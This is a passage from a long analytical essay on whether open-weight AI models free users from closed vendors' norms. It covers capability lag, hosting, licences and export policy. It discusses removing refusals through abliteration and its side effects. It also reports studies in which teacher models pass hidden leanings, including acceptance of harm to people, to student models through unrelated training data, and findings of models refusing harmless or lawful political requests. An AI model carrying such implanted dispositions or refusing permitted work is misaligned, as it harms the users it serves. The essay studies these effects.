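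Sudden jumps in model performance are a problem for any method of measuring the lag. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that the lag depends on whether we compare a trailing model with the next frontier model above it or below it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex, which it trailed by 5.3 months, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which it trailed by 4.4 months. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, but concedes that these hide sudden changes.

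### Reasons to think the lag is longer

Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Another measure of the lag is the number of months between a closed model first passing a given score on a test, such as 40% or 45%, and an open-weight model passing it. Across 17 benchmarks, this gave a lag in spring 2026 of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

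Part of that difference may come from the testing. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a faulty set-up can make a model slightly worse. But ordinary users rely on outside hosts too, so some of them have the same problem.

Everyday use also suggests a longer lag than public tests do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. The blogger thezvi likewise thinks in *On Kimi K3* that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and expects it to lose to the top closed models most of the time.

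Results for particular skills mostly fall between the extremes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and of six to seven months in cyber skills as of October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cyber lag at four to seven months for models it tested by July. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier.

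AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the big jumps made in April by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 apparently did not match them, since The Decoder reports that a British test found its cyber skills far behind the frontier. Some of the lag in cyber skills is also deliberate. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot limited the ability of K3's successor to carry out cyberattacks.

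Public indexes also can't include models that companies haven't released. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Fable 5 they estimate 114 days, assuming that the underlying model was ready in mid-February. If a closed vendor waits 114 days and an open-weight developer waits 30, a six-month lag between releases means almost nine months between finished models. Six months is the right figure for somebody who wants to leave ChatGPT, since she can't use the unreleased model either way, though the nine-month figure matters more in a race between companies.

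It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the one before to match the era's first leading closed model. Catching up took about 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began in September 2024, and five to six months in the current era of agents. But that trend has only three data points, and the 17-benchmark comparison shows the lag growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The two findings can both be right, because closed models can pull ahead again after open-weight models match the first leading closed model of an era.

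The newest scores don't make clear how far open-weight models trail. On 1 September, Fable 5 led the Capabilities Index at 162.5 and Kimi K3 stood at 157.3, a gap of about five points. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights followed in early November. Within days, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on the Capabilities Index, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Scores on the two indexes can't be subtracted from each other, but soon after Kimi K3.1 Pro outranked one leading closed model, a stronger closed model was released.

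### What a lag means for lock-in

A six-month lag affects some users much more than others. Take a task of fixed difficulty, such as explaining how the drugs in a medication abortion work. Once an open-weight model can do it well, users have little reason to keep using closed models for that task, even as newer ones come out. In the five years after a closed model first manages the task, users depend on vendors for six months, or a tenth of the time. With the ten-month lag found in private tests, they depend on vendors for a sixth of the time.

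Someone who always wants the best model depends on vendors for all sixty months. By the time an open-weight model matches today's best closed model, vendors have released a better one, and this would still be true if the lag fell from six months to six weeks. A lawyer whose opponent uses the best model may feel she has to use it too, however good the second best has become.

Most people are probably somewhere in between, because they ask for harder things as models improve. Suppose closed and open-weight models both gain 14 points a year and stay 7 points apart. A user's needs start at the closed frontier and grow by r points a year. An open-weight model will meet them after

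7 / (14 − r)

years. If her needs don't grow, she waits six months. If they grow by 7 points a year she waits one year, and if they grow by 12 she waits three and a half. If they grow as fast as the frontier, she waits forever.

Many disputed norms concern tasks that models mastered long ago, such as explaining a drug's risks plainly. Open-weight models have mostly caught up on these tasks, and people stay with closed models for other reasons, such as habit or convenience, but seldom because of price. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

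The lag can disappear when a vendor's filter blocks a request. Opus 4.8 then answers in place of Fable 5, and it scored 157.7 on the Capabilities Index, almost the same as Kimi K3. A programmer whose request is blocked therefore gets help from a model no better overall than one she could download. This happens fairly often in some kinds of work. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its model, reports that Fable 5 fell back to another model on 13 of 80 tasks in Moonshot's own coding test and refused one more. On another coding test, Fable 5 fell back on 35% of tasks and scored 35, while K3 scored 42. Moonshot acknowledges that the fallbacks may have lowered Fable's score. It also chose the tests and ran many of them itself, so the results are better evidence that filters interrupt work than that K3 is better at programming.

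### When a few months could be decisive

The frontier has moved at a fairly steady speed so far, but that could change if AI takes over much of AI research, because a company with better models could then build their successors faster. Even if open-weight models stayed the same number of months behind, the gap in ability would grow. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. At four times that speed, it would be 28 points, about the distance between the original GPT-4o of May 2024 and Kimi K3. The lag itself could also grow if the leading company kept its best research model to itself.

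A company that far ahead might win most of the world's business, or become indispensable to a government, before anyone published a comparable model. Its norms at that moment could then persist because so many institutions depended on it. MacAskill and Davidson similarly warned that there might be only one leading company at a crucial time. An open-weight model that arrived six months later would still let people remove a refusal from their own copies, but the important decisions would already have been made.

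This is the most serious case for people who fear lock-in, and also the most speculative. Open-weight developers can also use AI to speed up their research, including closed models they rent. A chip shortage could slow the leader, however capable its models were. A large lead in ability would not by itself stop a government or the public from changing the leader's norms. But if the lead were decisive, the ease of removing safety training would offer almost no protection, because it can only be removed from models whose weights have been published.

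### Somewhere to run the model

A person who downloads Kimi K3 also needs a machine that can run it. The model has 2.8 trillion weights in a file of 1.56 terabytes. It uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or groups of weights, for each token, but the next token may use different ones, so the whole file normally has to stay in fast memory. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, the easiest set-up is eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. AMD (2026) tested the second of these. K3 barely fits on a single machine with eight B300s, and on B200 chips it needs at least sixteen. The cloud company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for serving many customers.

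A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 49 of them just to hold K3's file. Even at the 2025 price of just under $2,500 each, the cards would cost about $120,000, not including the equipment to connect them. Retraining a model generally takes more memory than running it, so a hobbyist who wants to alter K3 will probably have to rent machines.

Smaller models are much easier to run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. On that estimate, someone who wants to run a task of fixed difficulty on her own computer depends on vendors for 6 to 12 months of the five years.

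Osman (2026) implies a longer wait in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk about running AI on one's own hardware. Osman forecast that one such card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the start of 2028. The best closed models passed GLM-5.2's score in November 2025, so the total lag would be a little over two years, around two-fifths of the five-year period.

Most people can avoid the hardware problem by paying a company to run the model. When Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. An ordinary user can therefore use a nearly frontier model without buying a chip, but it will still have Moonshot's norms unless a host offers an altered version. For large models, then, escaping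 a norm depends more on what hosting companies are willing and allowed to sell than on what one determined person can do at home.

### Who publishes the best weights

Several large companies now keep their strongest models closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, up to Llama 4 in April 2025, but its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, is available only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data. The same data lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only, although Alibaba has published the weights of many other Qwen models.

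Companies that sell closed models sometimes also release weaker open-weight ones. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5, which scored about 9 points higher. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 12 points below the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released six weeks earlier. At their usual rate of progress, frontier models take about ten months to improve by 12 points. Companies have a reason not to give away models that compete with their main products, so such releases may continue for years without giving dissatisfied customers a close substitute.

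The closest substitutes come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that more Chinese companies are releasing open models this year, and calls K3.1 Pro the largest in the world. People's Daily Online is a state outlet with an interest in presenting the trend favourably, but the scores support the claim of a Chinese lead.

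Western companies have also released open-weight models this autumn. Mistral published Large 4, with a trillion weights, in late October. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. These releases make the supply of open-weight models less dependent on China, but for now the best one is still Chinese.

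### Can open release pay?

Scott Alexander and others doubt that open-weight releases will continue, and there is an economic reason to agree. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model. Running it costs $2 per million tokens, and the developer charges $3 to recover the training cost. If the weights are free, a host that spent nothing on training can charge $2.10 and still make a profit. Customers move to the host, and the developer never gets its $100 million back. The website BestHub describes something like this in China, where cloud companies sold cheap coding subscriptions based on models that other companies had trained.

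Developers have responded by tightening their licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, which Willison quotes, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has also limited free commercial use, according to BestHub, while leaving personal projects and academic research free.

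The matching prices Willison saw on OpenRouter would make sense if Moonshot's agreements stop hosts from undercutting it, but the hosts may simply have had high costs of their own. Either way, the licence suggests that a developer can publish weights and still earn money from them, provided it gets a share of what large hosts earn.

This arrangement could limit access to altered models. The K3 licence covers "derivative works" as well as the original, so a large host needs Moonshot's agreement to sell a version with the safety training removed. Moonshot could refuse, or set conditions on what the altered model may do. The requirement doesn't affect a nurse who alters her own copy, or a host with less than $20 million in revenue. Peter hoped organisations would offer altered models to the public, but a large company that wanted to do so with K3 would again depend on its developer's permission.

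Some companies can afford to publish weights without earning anything from them directly. Nvidia, which signed Microsoft's July 2026 letter, profits from selling chips, and Amazon from renting out computers. But these companies don't need to build the best model, and their results reflect that. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143 in June, about 14 points below what Kimi K3 scored a month later, a gap equal to a full year of progress at the frontier.

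The claim that open release is unsustainable is therefore most convincing for weights that are both free for every use and close to the frontier. It is less convincing for open weights in general, because users need only one good publisher at a time. If five companies published strong models and each independently had an even chance of stopping, the chance that all five would stop would be about 3%. But their decisions aren't independent, because several of the companies face the same government, similar investors and the same rising training costs.

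### Permission to publish

Governments could reduce the supply of new open-weight models faster than economic pressures would. Officials have more reason to worry about these models as they become stronger. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed vendor could try to detect such work and ban the user, but Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, can't do that for copies on other people's machines.

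American policy has so far concentrated on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly does not cover open ones. The article also describes a disagreement over whether publishing weights should be harder. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, answers that attackers can adapt within a week but a hospital cannot, and that companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

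Chinese models also face the risk of a US ban, which Interconnected raised when K3's weights came out. The effect on lock-in would depend on what the ban covered, but it would first affect the hosted services that make it easy to leave closed models. If American hosts could no longer serve Chinese models, people could still run copies at home, but K3 is far too big for most people to run. They would have to use smaller models or weaker American and European ones.

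The Chinese government could also restrict open-weight releases by the country's developers. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Officials could still refuse a licence, and the exemption may not cover unpublished models. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal did not stop releases immediately.

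### If the releases stopped

If every developer stopped publishing open-weight models tomorrow, existing copies would keep working but become outdated. On 1 September Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind the frontier. If nobody published a better open-weight model and the frontier kept gaining 14 points a year, K3 would be about 33 points behind by September 2028, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and Fable 5. Volunteers could slow this by retraining K3 on newer material or connecting it to a search engine, though developers of closed models could do the same.

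Whether this mattered would again depend on the task. The nurse could still use an altered copy to explain how a familiar drug works, as long as someone kept the medical facts up to date. A scientist who needed a model to design her next experiment might by then have gone back to a vendor and accepted its norms.

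## What removing refusals leaves in place

Suppose a woman with a terminal illness asks a closed model about her choices at the end of life, and it declines to discuss them. She switches to an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed. Its answer describes stopping treatment and moving into a hospice as the standard course, and covers what to expect there. It doesn't mention that some people want every available treatment until the end, or that some countries allow doctors to help a patient die. She now gets an answer instead of a refusal, but it presents a single view as the normal one.

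This example is invented, but the distinction matters for the claim that people can escape a model's norms. Those norms include what a model recommends, assumes, treats as normal and leaves out, and removing refusals is not meant to change any of these. Some of them don't come from safety training. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) explain in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that models learn to predict likely text and so favour the views most common in their training data. English speakers and people in richer countries wrote much of that data. A view that few people have written about may therefore stay rare in a model's answers even after its refusals are removed.

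Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models show how a developer can reduce refusals without loosening its norms. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put 16 pointed questions in Chinese about subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet to several generations of Qwen. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Communist Party propaganda). A model from April 2025 refused four of the questions and averaged 4.83 on the rest. Two models from February 2026 refused none and averaged 5, so counting only refusals would have made them look freer than the older model. On matching questions about Western events, the models scored about 1. The sample is small, and Frank found that AI judges report political evasion two to three times as often as people do, so the exact scores don't mean much.

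Closed models do this too. Dai and colleagues found that when asked to repeat a text, OpenAI's newer models often summarize it neutrally or point the user to an authoritative source instead of refusing.

Even some refusals can survive an attempt to remove them. When Frank removed the general safety refusals from one Qwen model, it still refused 35% of questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and evaded another 23%. Removing the political refusals instead stopped it from refusing, but 39% of its answers then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. These figures include versions that Frank altered so heavily that their writing began to break down. Three other models never named the wrong event after the same treatment, so the result depends greatly on the model.

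### Side effects on other decisions

Removing refusals can also change other behaviour unintentionally. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this in July 2026 using decisions about shares. Abliteration is a common way of removing refusals. Fafuła compared two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with versions that one outside developer had altered to stop them refusing.

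Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote a sentence arguing against its own decision. Each of the four models made five attempts at each decision for 60 companies over 18 weeks, which gave 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. Whether a share price rises or falls in a given week is close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between an original model and its altered version reflects inclination, not skill. The original models never refused the task, so the alteration had no refusals to remove.

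Both altered models were more optimistic than their originals. Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and Qwen 7.4 points more often. The gap appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. Both altered models also wrote longer self-criticism, in which words expressing doubt fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 in Qwen.

On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109, while Gemma's fell by only 0.008. However, the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.6 or lower nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%. Because the same developer altered both models, Fafuła concludes that the difference comes from the models themselves.

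Only the shift towards optimism confirms a prediction that Fafuła properly registered in advance. The study covers a single task, in Polish, using models altered by one developer. Optimism about Polish shares is not a moral norm, and an altered model may not be equally optimistic about chemotherapy. But the results suggest that removing refusals is a clumsy way to choose a model's norms. The woman with the terminal illness could still get the one-sided answer she would have wanted to change, from a model that also expresses less doubt, which she never asked for.

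Removing refusals seems to leave moral judgement intact in some models and damage it in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports scores on a test of 48 moral judgements before and after removal. The changes for OLMo and Qwen were no larger than those from random alterations of the same size, but Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore has to test it to find out which of its developer's judgements remain.

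### Do open and closed models share norms?

If open-weight and closed models start with much the same norms, switching from a closed model to an open-weight one with its refusals removed would change little besides the refusals. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of similarity. The researchers gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They then used software to score how close pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and GPT-4o, a closed one, scored 0.81. When asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

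*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) argues that these scores look higher than they should because they were compared only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. Two answers to the same request will be much closer than that because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study.

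Some of the effect remains under this stricter test. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is weak evidence of whether an open-weight model resembles a closed one.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted metaphors for time and found that 80.5% of answers from 15 closed models compared it to a river. In the original team's data from 43 open-weight models, the share was 90.2%. The models were of different ages and the wording of the request differed slightly, but the river was clearly the most common answer in both groups. Nobody has measured how often people would give it. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit.

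So open-weight and closed models can share a strong default, at least for metaphors about time. This is weak evidence that they share norms, and research on values suggests that they don't. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a survey that psychologists use to find out which concerns, such as fairness or loyalty, shape people's moral judgements. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people in the concerns they relied on, and the differences were larger among more capable models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company generally have similar priorities when values conflict. Someone who switches to another developer's models can therefore expect somewhat different norms, though the new developer will have chosen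 them.

The woman could also ask her model what other people in her position choose. Schaeffer and colleagues found that closed models produced more varied metaphors when asked to be original or to avoid clichés, although these requests didn't reliably increase the number of distinct ideas. Asking for alternatives is much easier than changing models, but she will only do it if she suspects that the first answer left something out.

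### How a closed model's norms could spread

Open-weight models might also acquire a closed model's norms through distillation. A developer can put thousands of questions to a closed model and train an open-weight model to imitate the answers. The open-weight model gains skill, but it may also pick up the closed model's habits, such as which options it mentions first. If the closed model always presents hospice care as standard, the open-weight model may learn to do the same, and removing its refusals later would not target that habit.

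Experiments show that one model can pick up another's leanings by training on its answers to unrelated questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026) trained versions of Llama, the "teachers", to favour opposite sides in American survey questions, for instance Democrats or Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from one of three sets: common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. Small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, the "students", were trained on those answers. In every combination, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers', even when the answers were all solutions to maths problems.

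Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found something similar for attitudes to harm. They trained one version of a Qwen model to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid them. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained student models on only the correct answers. They tested the students on workplace dilemmas that set a business goal against a risk of hurting someone. An older, smaller Qwen model avoided the harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For IBM's Granite model, the figures were 52% and 28%. Further training made the students more cautious but did not erase the difference between students of an ordinary teacher and students of the harm-accepting one.

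The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher, and it almost disappeared in Granite. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a fondness for cats, dogs or tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen when the teacher's answers were only lists of numbers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distillation can pass on bias but does not preserve behaviour overall. One distilled model refused 32% of harmless questions in an ethics test, compared with 0.5% for a model with ordinary instruction training.

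Direct evidence about closed models is much thinner. Both Liu, Xu and colleagues and Tang and Yen used open-weight teacher models that they had deliberately given strong leanings. Neither group traced a norm from ChatGPT or Claude into an open-weight model that people use. The similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o is consistent with such a transfer, and Jiang and colleagues mention AI-written training data as a possible cause, but they also suggest that developers may share sources of data. DeepSeek-V3 was just as similar to a model from Alibaba. Distillation is therefore a plausible way for a vendor's norms to reach people who have left its service, but how often this happens is unknown.

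### Exchanging one developer's norms for another's

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so someone who leaves an American vendor may end up with a model shaped by Chinese law and politics. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with 216 requests for lawful, peaceful political help, such as organising a petition or writing about a policy. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the places and governments they named, with one about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place.

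Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China but only 24% of the same requests about other countries. Kimi K2.6 drew up a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. Across all three settings, the models also refused requests to organise people in support of the government more often (54%) than requests that criticised the government without organising anyone (42%).

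The four models were DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6, Doubao and Qwen3.8 Max. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) treats DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2.6 as open-weight. Liu, Yu and colleagues' separate open-weight group contains only two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which together refused 37% of the requests about China and 22% of those about other countries. Four closed American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about other countries, so caution about Chinese politics is not unique to Chinese developers.

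Some of these refusals may come from filters that aren't included with the downloaded weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's filter as refusals and could not separate them from the model's own behaviour. In the financial study, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports when the researchers used Moonshot's own service. Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. The researchers found that such refusals depended on how they accessed the model. But filters can't fully explain Chinese models' reticence, because DeepSeek's R1 avoided political questions even when researchers ran it privately.

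Chinese models also differ from one another. Frank compared how often 38 models refused questions about sensitive Chinese subjects with how often they refused matching questions about the West. Only four had a gap of more than 20 percentage points, and one of those was Amazon's Nova. Kimi K2, an earlier model than the one Liu, Yu and colleagues tested, had a gap of 9 points. Frank mostly asked about events and policies, whereas Liu, Yu and colleagues often asked for help organising people, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

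How much a user loses by switching from a closed model to an open Chinese one depends on what they need. An American who wants frank advice about dying may never ask the Chinese model about anything it was trained to avoid. A Chinese student abroad who is planning a vigil could find it more restrictive than the closed model she left. She might find a version with the refusals removed that helps with the vigil, but its account of what the vigil commemorates could still follow the party line.

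### Training in new norms

Varshney and Peter propose retraining the model instead of only removing its refusals. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried this on eleven versions of Llama whose survey answers ranged from almost completely Republican to almost completely Democratic. They trained each version to imitate a new set of answers. When 40% to 60% of these were the Democratic choice, every version ended up evenly balanced. Larger shares moved the models towards the Democrats and smaller ones towards the Republicans. The training therefore replaced the models' political leanings, which removing refusals is not designed to do.

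When the team instead trained the models on comparisons between a better and a worse answer, the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to regain balance. Some combinations of methods could not restore balance to some versions at all. A leaning that had been reversed could also be easier to change. After three stages of training, further training towards the opposite party flipped 62% to 83% of a model's answers if an earlier stage had reversed its leaning, compared with 25% to 28% if its leaning had stayed the same throughout.

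The models also tended to favor the majority view in their training examples more strongly than the examples did. If a hospice and a group of patients retrained a model to discuss the end of life, and 70% of their examples recommended hospice care, the model might recommend it much more than 70% of the time. A minority view that the group meant to include could almost vanish. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that this exaggeration was smaller when models reasoned before answering. The leaning also spread, more weakly, to questions that the training had not covered, so the group would need to check the model's answers on subjects they had never thought about.

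Some organisations already retrain models, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's and Jacaranda Health did with Llama 2. It is harder to establish what it takes an organisation to replace a model's norms and how well the new ones hold, but the Llama experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues gives some idea of the work. They began with 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, set some aside for testing, and had GPT-5.6 Sol reword each of the others 25 times. That gave them fewer than 5,000 such questions to train on, which a small organisation could manage.

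But the experiment was easier than the hospice's task. Its questions were multiple-choice, and the answers came from existing surveys. The hospice would have to write full answers about dying, agree on which views to include and have people check what the model learned. That work could easily cost more than the computing. Having ChatGPT or Claude write the answers could save money, but it might train a vendor's norms into the model the hospice had chosen to avoid those norms.
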